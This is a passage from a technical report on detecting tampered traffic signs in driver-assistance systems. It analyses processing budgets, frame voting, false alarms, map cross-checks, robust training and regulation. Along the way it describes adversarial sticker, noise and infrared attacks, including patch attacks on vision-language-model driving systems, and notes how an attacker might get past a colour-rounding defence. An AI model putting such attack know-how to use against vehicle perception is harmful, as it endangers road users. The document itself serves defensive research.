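| 5 | 2.9 ms |
| 11, the most in any frame of the city video | 1.3 ms |

Even these figures are optimistic, because each additional sign takes about 35 milliseconds to classify. The system made 10,371 recognition decisions on the drive. If each was one classification, it classified an average of only about 0.6 signs per searched frame, compared with 1.8 in the city video. At the city video's average, the system would have run at about 13 frames per second on the road, which is below the minimum even without a tampering detector.

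In *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System*, Qureshi, Hassan and colleagues (2026) found similarly little spare processing time on the same type of board. Their sign recognition ran at 18 frames per second alone and at 15 with a lane departure warning added. By this standard, a car that already runs both would have no processing time left for a tampering detector.

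PatchBlock takes 317 milliseconds per small image, far too long for this time limit. A detector as large as Edge-TSR's classifier would also be too slow, at about 35 milliseconds per sign. A small autoencoder might be fast enough when only one or two signs are in view.

The main results come from networks that used 32-bit numbers and ran without TensorRT. When Mishra and colleagues converted both networks to TensorRT, bench throughput rose only from 31.6 to 34.7 frames per second, which saved about 8 milliseconds per searched frame. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers made almost no further difference.

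Even with TensorRT, each sign took about 16 milliseconds. The team attributes most of that time to cropping, resizing and converting the picture on the main processor. A tampering detector should therefore reuse the crop already prepared for the classifier. The team expects larger time savings from preparing crops on the graphics processor and classifying several at once.

Searching fewer frames would also free time, but it would lower recall, the share of signs recognized correctly. Mishra's team tested two controllers that skipped more frames when the processor was busy. The controllers raised throughput by 11% and 13% but lowered recall by 19 and 26 percentage points. The processor is busiest when many signs are in view, which is when skipping frames does the most harm.

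### Distance traveled between checks

At 16.18 frames per second, the system searches for signs every 0.185 seconds. The next table converts this interval to distances, assuming that the sign is readable for 50 m and that the first three classifications agree, so the system locks the label on the third.

| Speed | Distance between searches | Distance from first reading to lock | Searches in 50 m |
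|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5 m | 3.1 m | 32 |
| 50 km/h | 2.6 m | 5.1 m | 19 |
| 71 km/h | 3.7 m | 7.3 m | 13 |
| 100 km/h | 5.2 m | 10.3 m | 9 |
| 130 km/h | 6.7 m | 13.4 m | 7 |

The car can therefore usually collect enough readings, even at high speed. But some signs, such as those at junctions and highway exits, come into view late. On the drive, the car sometimes passed such signs at high speed before the system had collected enough readings.

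A tampering detector doesn't need to check every sign in every search. At 71 km/h, checking each sign once instead of 13 times would allow about 190 milliseconds per check, if signs came one at a time. The check would have to run alongside recognition to avoid delaying the next frames.

Deciding when to run that one check is harder. To flag a sign before its label locks, the detector must use one of the first three crops, which are the smallest. Edge-TSR accepts signs as small as 15 pixels wide, which is too small to show a small sticker clearly. A later crop shows more detail, but checking it helps only if a flag can cancel a locked label. If there is time for two checks, a developer could run one before the label locks and another when the sign fills more of the picture.

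### Why voting doesn't remove a sticker

Voting works well against errors that come and go. If the classifier gives a sign the same wrong label in a share p of frames, independently from frame to frame, the chance that this label wins a majority of five votes is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Frames misread | Chance that the vote is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
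| 80% | 94% |
| 93% | 99.7% |

Voting across frames suppresses errors that occur in fewer than half of them but makes more frequent errors nearly certain to determine the result. In a drive-by test, one of the patterns from Jia's team made a detection network classify a 40 sign as 60 in 93% of the frames. If errors in different frames were independent, voting would have made that attack more reliable.

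The infrared attack from Zimmer and colleagues also fooled the classifier in most frames as the car approached. They therefore expect checks for consistency between frames to have little effect on it. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found similar persistence in driving systems built on vision-language models. Errors caused by a patch lasted six to eight frames, so according to the paper, requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop them.

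Even without tampering, a classifier's errors on successive pictures of a sign are far from independent. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured this on series of GTSRB pictures, each showing one sign as a car approached it. They added realistic rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other disturbances, most of which stayed the same throughout a series. The classifier got 7.89% of single pictures wrong. Voting over all the pictures so far gave an error rate of 3.69% at the tenth picture.

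If the errors had been independent, with the same 7.89% rate for every picture, fewer than 0.1% of signs would still have been mislabeled after ten votes. The actual share was much higher because dirt stays on a sign as the car approaches, as a sticker would.

The same problem affects a tampering detector's false alarms. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean crops, and the car reacts only if the detector flags at least three of a sign's five crops. If the errors were independent, the car would react to about one clean sign in 100,000. But suppose half of the false flags come from the 0.5% of clean signs that are so worn or oddly mounted that the detector flags them every time. The car would then react to about one clean sign in 200. A developer who multiplied the per-crop rates would underestimate false alarms about 500-fold.

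### Voting combined with other defenses

In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026) combined voting with three other measures. They used two forward cameras, one with a 50° field of view and one with a 25° field for distant signs. Their system first simplifies each picture, as in feature squeezing, by storing colors in 5 bits and applying a small median filter.

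It then softens the network's outputs. A network normally turns its raw class scores z into probabilities with an exponential function. The team divides the scores by 3 first:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/3) / Σ e^(zⱼ/3)

For raw scores of 6, 2 and 0, this softening lowers the top probability from 0.98 to 0.71. The order of the classes stays the same, so softening alone can't correct a label. It can change which detections pass a confidence threshold, and it shrinks the gradients an attacker uses.

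Next, the system picks whichever of the two cameras gives less uncertain detections for each frame. It measures uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ p log p, averaged over all objects detected in each camera's image. Finally, it takes a vote over 5 to 7 frames, giving more weight to sharp, high-contrast frames with confident detections.

Choosing the more certain camera could lead the system to accept a wrong label. Suppose there are only two classes, and one camera gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 while the other gives the right label 0.7. Their entropies are 0.33 and 0.61, so the system uses the first camera, which is wrong. An attack that produces confident errors would tend to cause the same mistake.

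Joshi's team tested the combination on 100 one-second clips of traffic signs and lights, with five disturbed versions of each. The defenses lowered the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. Against noise designed with knowledge of the defenses, the rate fell from 42.1% to 26.4%. Against another informed attack, computed over windows of seven frames to get past the vote, it fell from 39.8% to 23.7%.

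These results show some benefit against informed attackers, but the attack tested may not have been the strongest possible. It averaged its gradients over the defense's steps, but averaging does not help with rounding colors to 5 bits, which gives almost no usable gradient. An attacker who replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation might do better.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is against attacks. The team counts missed objects and badly placed boxes as attack successes, and many of its disturbances are natural, such as rain and glare. It attributes all 548 remaining failures to causes such as bad weather, hidden signs, glare, voting delay and small or unfamiliar signs. None of its categories covers adversarial noise, although it reports an 18.2% success rate for PGD noise.

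An earlier version of the paper (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) reported the same main results but described clips of at least 15 seconds and a different way of softening outputs, which requires extra training. The later paper describes one-second clips and no extra training. These changes should have altered the results at least slightly, so the matching results are a further reason for doubt.

The comparison of voting windows is more useful because only the window length changes. The distances in the table are for a car at 100 km/h.

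| Frames in window | Delay | Distance traveled | Mean average precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 ms | 2.8 m | 78.1% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 167 ms | 4.6 m | 79.3% | 19.1% |
| 7 | 233 ms | 6.5 m | 79.8% | 18.2% |
| 15 | 500 ms | 13.9 m | 80.2% | 17.8% |
| 30 | 1,000 ms | 27.8 m | 80.3% | 17.6% |

Extending the window from 7 to 30 frames adds only 0.5 points of precision and delays the result by a full second. This may be because short windows already remove most brief errors, leaving persistent ones that longer windows can't remove.

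Even with seven frames, the team attributes some missed highway signs to the delay. The paper gives the share of highway errors from these misses as 12.0% in one place and 24.1% in another.

Joshi and colleagues call the window causal, which normally means that it contains only the current and past frames. But their published algorithm also includes later frames, and their example window for frame t runs from t − 3 to t + 3. A car would have to wait for those later frames, which are already available in a recorded clip. A window with only current and past frames could give an answer immediately, but its accuracy might be lower than the table shows.

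The paper also gives a processing time of 16.6 milliseconds per pair of frames, excluding the wait for the vote. The team ran its tests on Nvidia A100 graphics cards, which are made for data centers, and an Orin Nano would take much longer.

The entropy step chooses a camera and never flags a sign, although the paper describes it as anomaly detection. The paper gives no false positive rate for tampering flags. In a small physical test, the team photographed printed signs in 15 arrangements of rain, glare, dirt and partial covering. The failure rate was 28.7%, close to the 31.2% for simulated versions, but none of the arrangements included a sticker designed to fool the network.

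### Detectors that compare frames

A detector could also compare a sign's appearance across successive frames. A sign is flat and rigid, so its crops should match, apart from blur and lighting, after software has scaled and straightened them. Adversarial noise that an intruder computes separately for each frame would not match. A sticker on the camera lens would also cause a mismatch, because it would stay in one place in the picture while the sign moved. The check would miss a sticker on the sign itself, which grows and moves with the sign.

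Few published detectors work this way. *AD²* (2026) describes one for systems that turn camera images directly into driving commands. The detector feeds images from three overlapping cameras, taken at two successive moments, into a network trained to recognize inconsistencies. This should suit tampering that affects one camera or changes quickly, but a sticker on a sign would look much the same to all three cameras at both moments.

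A sign's label history could also provide evidence of tampering. Groß's team estimated how likely a label was to be wrong from the share of earlier readings that agreed with it, the number of different labels so far and the confidence of each reading. These estimates were much better than those from single pictures. But a sticker that causes the same confident misreading every time produces a consistent history, so the wrong label would seem reliable. Label changes are weak evidence of tampering because they also happen with clean signs. In the city video, Edge-TSR without locking changed a sign's label in 2.2% of consecutive observations.

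Averaging anomaly scores over frames might help more with stickers. In the earlier example, a clean crop scored 0.004, a crop with a 10 by 10 pixel sticker scored 0.0074, and the threshold was 0.009. Suppose that clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.002, entirely because of momentary blur, which puts the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the clean average. Averaging nine independent scores cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a threshold with the same margin would be about 0.0057, and the sticker's score would exceed it.

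Real scores would improve less, because some signs always score high and neighboring frames often have the same blur. The detector would also need nine crops of each sign, which take about 1.5 seconds to collect at Edge-TSR's speed on the road. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 21 m in that time.

The consistency check from Chen and colleagues avoids this wait because it needs only a single frame. It ran in real time in their road test, but on the Orin Nano, the segmentation network it requires would take far more than the 14.6 milliseconds left over in the Edge-TSR trial.

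## False alarms and what the vehicle does after a flag

Even if a detector fits into the car's spare processing time, most of its alarms will be false because tampered signs are rare. How much this matters depends on what the car does after a flag, since checking the sign again does almost no harm but braking suddenly can cause a crash.

### How many flags are correct

Let π be the share of tampered signs on the road, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Of all the signs a car passes, the detector correctly flags a share πd and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f. Bayes' rule divides the correct flags by all flags to give the chance that a flagged sign is really a tampered one:

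P(tampered | flag) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The table assumes that one sign in 10,000 is tampered and that a car passes 200 signs an hour. Both numbers are only illustrations.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 1 in 7,000 | 140 an hour |
| 94% | 5% | 1 in 533 | 10 an hour |
| 94% | 1% | 1 in 107 | 2 an hour |
| 94% | 0.005% | 2 in 3 | 1 in 100 hours |

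The first two rows roughly match the results for the feature autoencoder and image autoencoder that Martinović and colleagues tested against their strongest noise. The other two rows are hypothetical. The team measured its rates per crop, but the table uses them as rates per sign.

Nobody knows what share of signs are tampered with. About 2% of the signs in the National Highways pictures had vandalized faces, but most vandals aren't trying to fool a camera. Vandalism matters more as a source of false alarms. If 2% of signs were vandalized and the detector flagged half of them, those flags alone would give a false positive rate of 1%. If only one sign in a million were tampered with, one flag in 54 would be correct even with the detector in the last row.

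A false positive rate of 0.005% is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n different clean signs, its false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Testing on the 420 or so physical signs in the German test set could therefore establish only that the rate is below 0.7%, which still allows more than one false alarm an hour. Demonstrating 0.005% would take 60,000 different clean signs without a false alarm, or 300 hours of driving past signs the car had not seen before.

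### The argument for accepting a 70% false positive rate

Martinović's team considers the feature autoencoder's false positive rate acceptable because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed detection. If the detector misses a tampered stop sign, the car may drive through a junction without stopping, whereas a false alarm makes it take a precaution, such as asking a person to take over, choosing another route or checking its own systems. The team appeals to the fail-safe principle, which puts safety before performance.

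At 140 false alarms an hour, a car that requested the driver's help after each flag would do so about every 26 seconds. The driver would in effect be driving by hand, and would probably learn to dismiss the requests. A correct flag would come about once every 50 hours, after about 7,000 false ones. Changing routes wouldn't help, because the detector would flag 70% of the clean signs there too.

The argument is stronger if the cautious action is a second, slower check that the driver never notices. The feature autoencoder would then be a first filter, but a poor one, because it would still send 70% of clean signs to the slower check. The team plans to look for ways to lower this false-alarm rate.

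### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A miss can be far worse than a false alarm without justifying a 70% false positive rate, because clean signs outnumber tampered ones so heavily. Let M be the average harm that a flag would have prevented on a tampered sign, and F the average cost of responding to a false alarm. If a sign's score implies a probability p that it is tampered, flagging it pays when

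p · M > (1 − p) · F

Anomaly scores are rarely true probabilities, so in practice a developer would measure d and f at several thresholds and pick the one with the lowest expected cost per sign:

π(1 − d) · M + (1 − π)f · F

The next table does this for a hypothetical detector, again with one tampered sign in 10,000. It gives the total harm over 10,000 signs, where 160 means as much harm as 160 false alarms.

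| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Cost if M = 100F | Cost if M = 1,000F | Cost if M = 10,000F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 30 | 210 | 2,010 |
| Middle | 94% | 1% | 106 | 160 | 700 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 501 | 510 | 600 |

The high threshold is best in the first case, the middle one in the second and the low one in the third. If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the middle threshold is slightly worse than no detector. A gentler response lowers F, which makes a more sensitive detector worthwhile.

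By the same rule, a detector that catches every tampered sign but wrongly flags 70% of clean ones is better than no detector only if a miss does more than 7,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. For it to be better than a detector with 94% detection and 1% false positives, the ratio would have to exceed 115,000. M and F are averages, so their ratio could fall short even if a fatal crash is that much worse than a moment's slowing, as it may well be. Many misread signs lead to no crash, because the driver reads the sign correctly or the road is empty, and a false alarm occasionally causes a rear-end collision because the car brakes for no visible reason. Without measurements of M or F, the 70% rate is hard to defend for any response that a driver or the traffic behind would notice.

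### Responses to a flagged sign

After a flag, the car no longer has a trustworthy label for the sign. It may be unable to distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, though an octagonal outline or a junction ahead would strongly suggest a stop sign. The table compares six possible responses.

| Response | If it is a speed limit | If it is a stop sign | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
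| Ignore the sign | Acceptable if the current speed is safe | Dangerous | The car disregards a real sign |
| Keep the last valid limit | Good if the false limit is higher, poor if the real limit has dropped | No help | Wrong speed until the next sign |
| Check a map | Good if the map is current | Good if the map is current | Very low |
| Look again when closer | Good | Good only while the car can still stop | Very low |
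| Slow gently | Good if the real limit may be lower | Good | A short delay |
| Alert the driver | Good if the driver is attentive | Good only if early enough | Annoyance, then distrust |

Keeping the last limit would have prevented the acceleration in McAfee's test, where tape made a camera read 35 mph as 85. But it works badly where the limit drops. If a car leaves a 100 km/h road and the first 50 sign has been altered to read 80, keeping 100 is worse than believing the altered sign. Using the lower of the old limit and the new reading is safer, but an attacker could exploit that rule with a false 5 km/h sign on a fast road. The car should therefore slow only gradually until it has confirmed a large drop.

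The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) covers intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns about speeding or holds the car to the limit. The system has until two seconds after the car passes a sign to determine the limit. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 m in those two seconds, so a detector has time to use the last and largest image crop of the sign. In certain situations where the system has no limit to go by, it may show an assumed one with a question mark beside it. The same display would suit a flagged sign, because it shows the driver that the limit is uncertain without requiring any action.

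Stop signs need an earlier decision, and slowing gently while taking a second look works better than doing either alone. Suppose a car traveling at 50 km/h flags a possible stop sign 50 m ahead. If it holds its speed for 20 m to get a better view, it must then brake at 3.2 m/s² to stop at the sign. If it instead slows at 1.5 m/s² over those 20 m, it reaches about 42 km/h and can stop by braking at 2.2 m/s². By then the sign fills nearly three times as many pixels as before. If the flag turns out to be a false alarm, the car has slowed by less than 9 km/h.

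The vehicle should probably alert the driver only to flags that remain after these checks. Under the EU regulation, drivers can switch speed assistance off, and it comes back on the next time they start the car. A driver who gets two false alarms an hour has a good reason to switch it off on every trip, and would then lose the correct warnings too.

A driverless car has nobody to alert. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the new UN rules on automated driving distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. Doing this after every flag would disrupt driving more than any other response, so a driverless car needs either a very low false positive rate or good ways to resolve a flag by itself.

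### Checking a map

A map is the most useful second source because stickers, paint and light on the sign don't affect it. A patent application, *Computer-Assisted or Autonomous Driving Traffic Sign Recognition Method and Apparatus* (2022), proposes a way to check signs against one. The car takes the classifier's label, its confidence and the sign's location, and looks up a reference description of the sign that should be there. It searches onboard storage first and contacts a remote service only if the description is missing. It then uses the amount of disagreement and the classifier's confidence to decide whether the label is right. A sign at the wrong coordinates or height also counts as a disagreement. The application gives no test results.

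Maps also contain errors, mainly from new signs and roadworks. Suppose the map is wrong for 1% of signs, and the car acts only if the detector flags a sign and the map disagrees with the sign's label. If map and detector errors are independent, a detector with a 1% false positive rate causes a false alarm for 0.01% of clean signs, or about one every 50 hours. The car would still act on nearly all correct flags, because the false label on a tampered sign will usually disagree with the map. If one sign in 10,000 is tampered with, about half of the remaining alarms would be correct, compared with 1 in 107 for the detector alone.

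The two checks' errors may overlap less than if they were independent, because the signs most likely to be missing from the map are new and usually in good condition. A badly worn sign could fail both checks if the classifier misreads it, but in that case the car should not rely on the label.

A map check would also help against the posters from Ma's team, since the map has no sign at that spot. It would help less with signs that an attack hides from the detection network, because the patent's check starts only after the car recognizes a sign. To detect that a stop sign is missing, the car would have to look up the signs ahead on the map and compare them with the ones it detects.

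### Classifiers and signs that resist tampering

A car wouldn't need to flag tampered signs if its classifier read them correctly. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, whose photographs of an altered Speed Limit 35 sign were discussed earlier, proposes a training method, LAMDA, for this purpose. A vision-language model first writes a one-sentence description of the sign's shape, colors and symbols in each training picture. A text encoder turns these descriptions and the names of the sign classes into lists of numbers. During training, one extra loss term pulls the classifier's features toward the description of the correct class. Another trains the classifier to reflect which class names have similar meanings. The finished classifier runs without the language parts, so it takes no longer than an ordinary one.

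LAMDA raised the number of correct readings on those photographs from 6 to 12 out of 16, but the photographs all show the same sign. In much larger digital tests with the same kind of sticker attack, it raised accuracy by only 2 to 8 percentage points. On GTSRB, networks using LAMDA still misread 31% to 45% of the stickered signs. LAMDA helped more against shadows, raising one network's accuracy by 12.5 points. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, that network's accuracy on shadowed signs fell below that of ordinary training, so the content of the descriptions seems to matter.

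The researchers computed all these attacks against other networks and left attacks computed with access to the LAMDA-trained classifier for future work. The method is still attractive for a car with little spare computing power, because it adds no computation while driving and did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean signs. It gives no warning when it does misread a sign, though, so it is better used alongside a detector than in place of one.

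Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, changed the signs themselves. They looked for a set of designs S and a network F that together keep the loss low under the worst alteration δ an attacker can make:

min over S and F of the average of [ max over δ of L(F(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture of a sign from the set and y is its correct class. For each class, the team tried five alternative symbols, trained a network on attacked pictures of signs with each symbol, and kept the one that gave the best accuracy under attack. They then adjusted the symbols' colors step by step while continuing to train the network. Adjusting the colors helped more than changing the symbols.

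The team produced one set of designs to resist stickers covering about 5% of the picture and another to resist adversarial noise of up to 8 brightness levels. The table shows the accuracy under attack of networks all trained on attacked pictures, and people's accuracy in recognizing the signs without an attack.

| Designed to resist | Network, standard signs | Network, new signs | People, standard signs | People, new signs |
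|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 67.5% | 83.9% | 94% | 93% |
| Adversarial noise | 49.3% | 74.4% | 94% | 90% |

This was a harder test than LAMDA's in one respect, because the attacker had full access to the network. But the pictures were synthetic and the stickers were digital. The seven classes were warnings and bans, such as slippery road and no overtaking, and included no stop signs or speed limits. Road authorities would have to replace many signs, and cars would have to read both designs for years. The approach seems most practical for new signs or a country that is revising its designs anyway.

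### What the rules require

No current rule appears to require a car to detect tampered signs. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) comes fairly close, requiring manufacturers to assess the cybersecurity risks to each type of vehicle and build in measures that detect and prevent attacks. It clearly covers an intruder who adds noise to the camera images inside the car, but it may not cover a sticker on a sign, since it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The threats it lists include hacked servers, false messages and corrupted software updates. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an approval authority could ask about altered signs, but the requirements for vehicles don't mention them.

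Under the EU regulation on speed assistance, a system can be approved without being tested on tampered signs, such as those with stickers. The signs in the approval test must have no significant damage that affects their appearance, and the regulation gives vandalism as an example. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid or minimize errors in real driving, but it sets no numerical limit.

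Two international standards are relevant here, although neither is a law. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, which would include a classifier that misreads a sign. Martinović's team cites it to support prioritizing detection over avoiding false alarms. But needless braking is also a hazard of this kind, so the standard gives no general reason to favor one error over the other. ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar thinking to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Both are general frameworks for finding and reducing risks, so they are unlikely to prescribe a detector for one kind of input.

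In June 2026, a UN forum approved the newest rules, which are for self-driving cars (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One version is for countries to write into their own law. The other is a draft UN regulation that provides for vehicle approvals and is not yet in force. Under a notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

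Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The car must also obey traffic laws. The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the authorities review. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules set no numerical performance targets and don't mandate any technology. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

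The rules also limit how cautious a car can be. The draft has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that ordinary actions, such as slowing for traffic lights, don't violate it. Braking for clean signs many times an hour probably would violate it. But a careful driver would recognize a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drove past one without stopping would fall short of the human standard. The manufacturer would have to address both risks in its safety case, but could choose to use a detector, a map, a hardened classifier or some combination.
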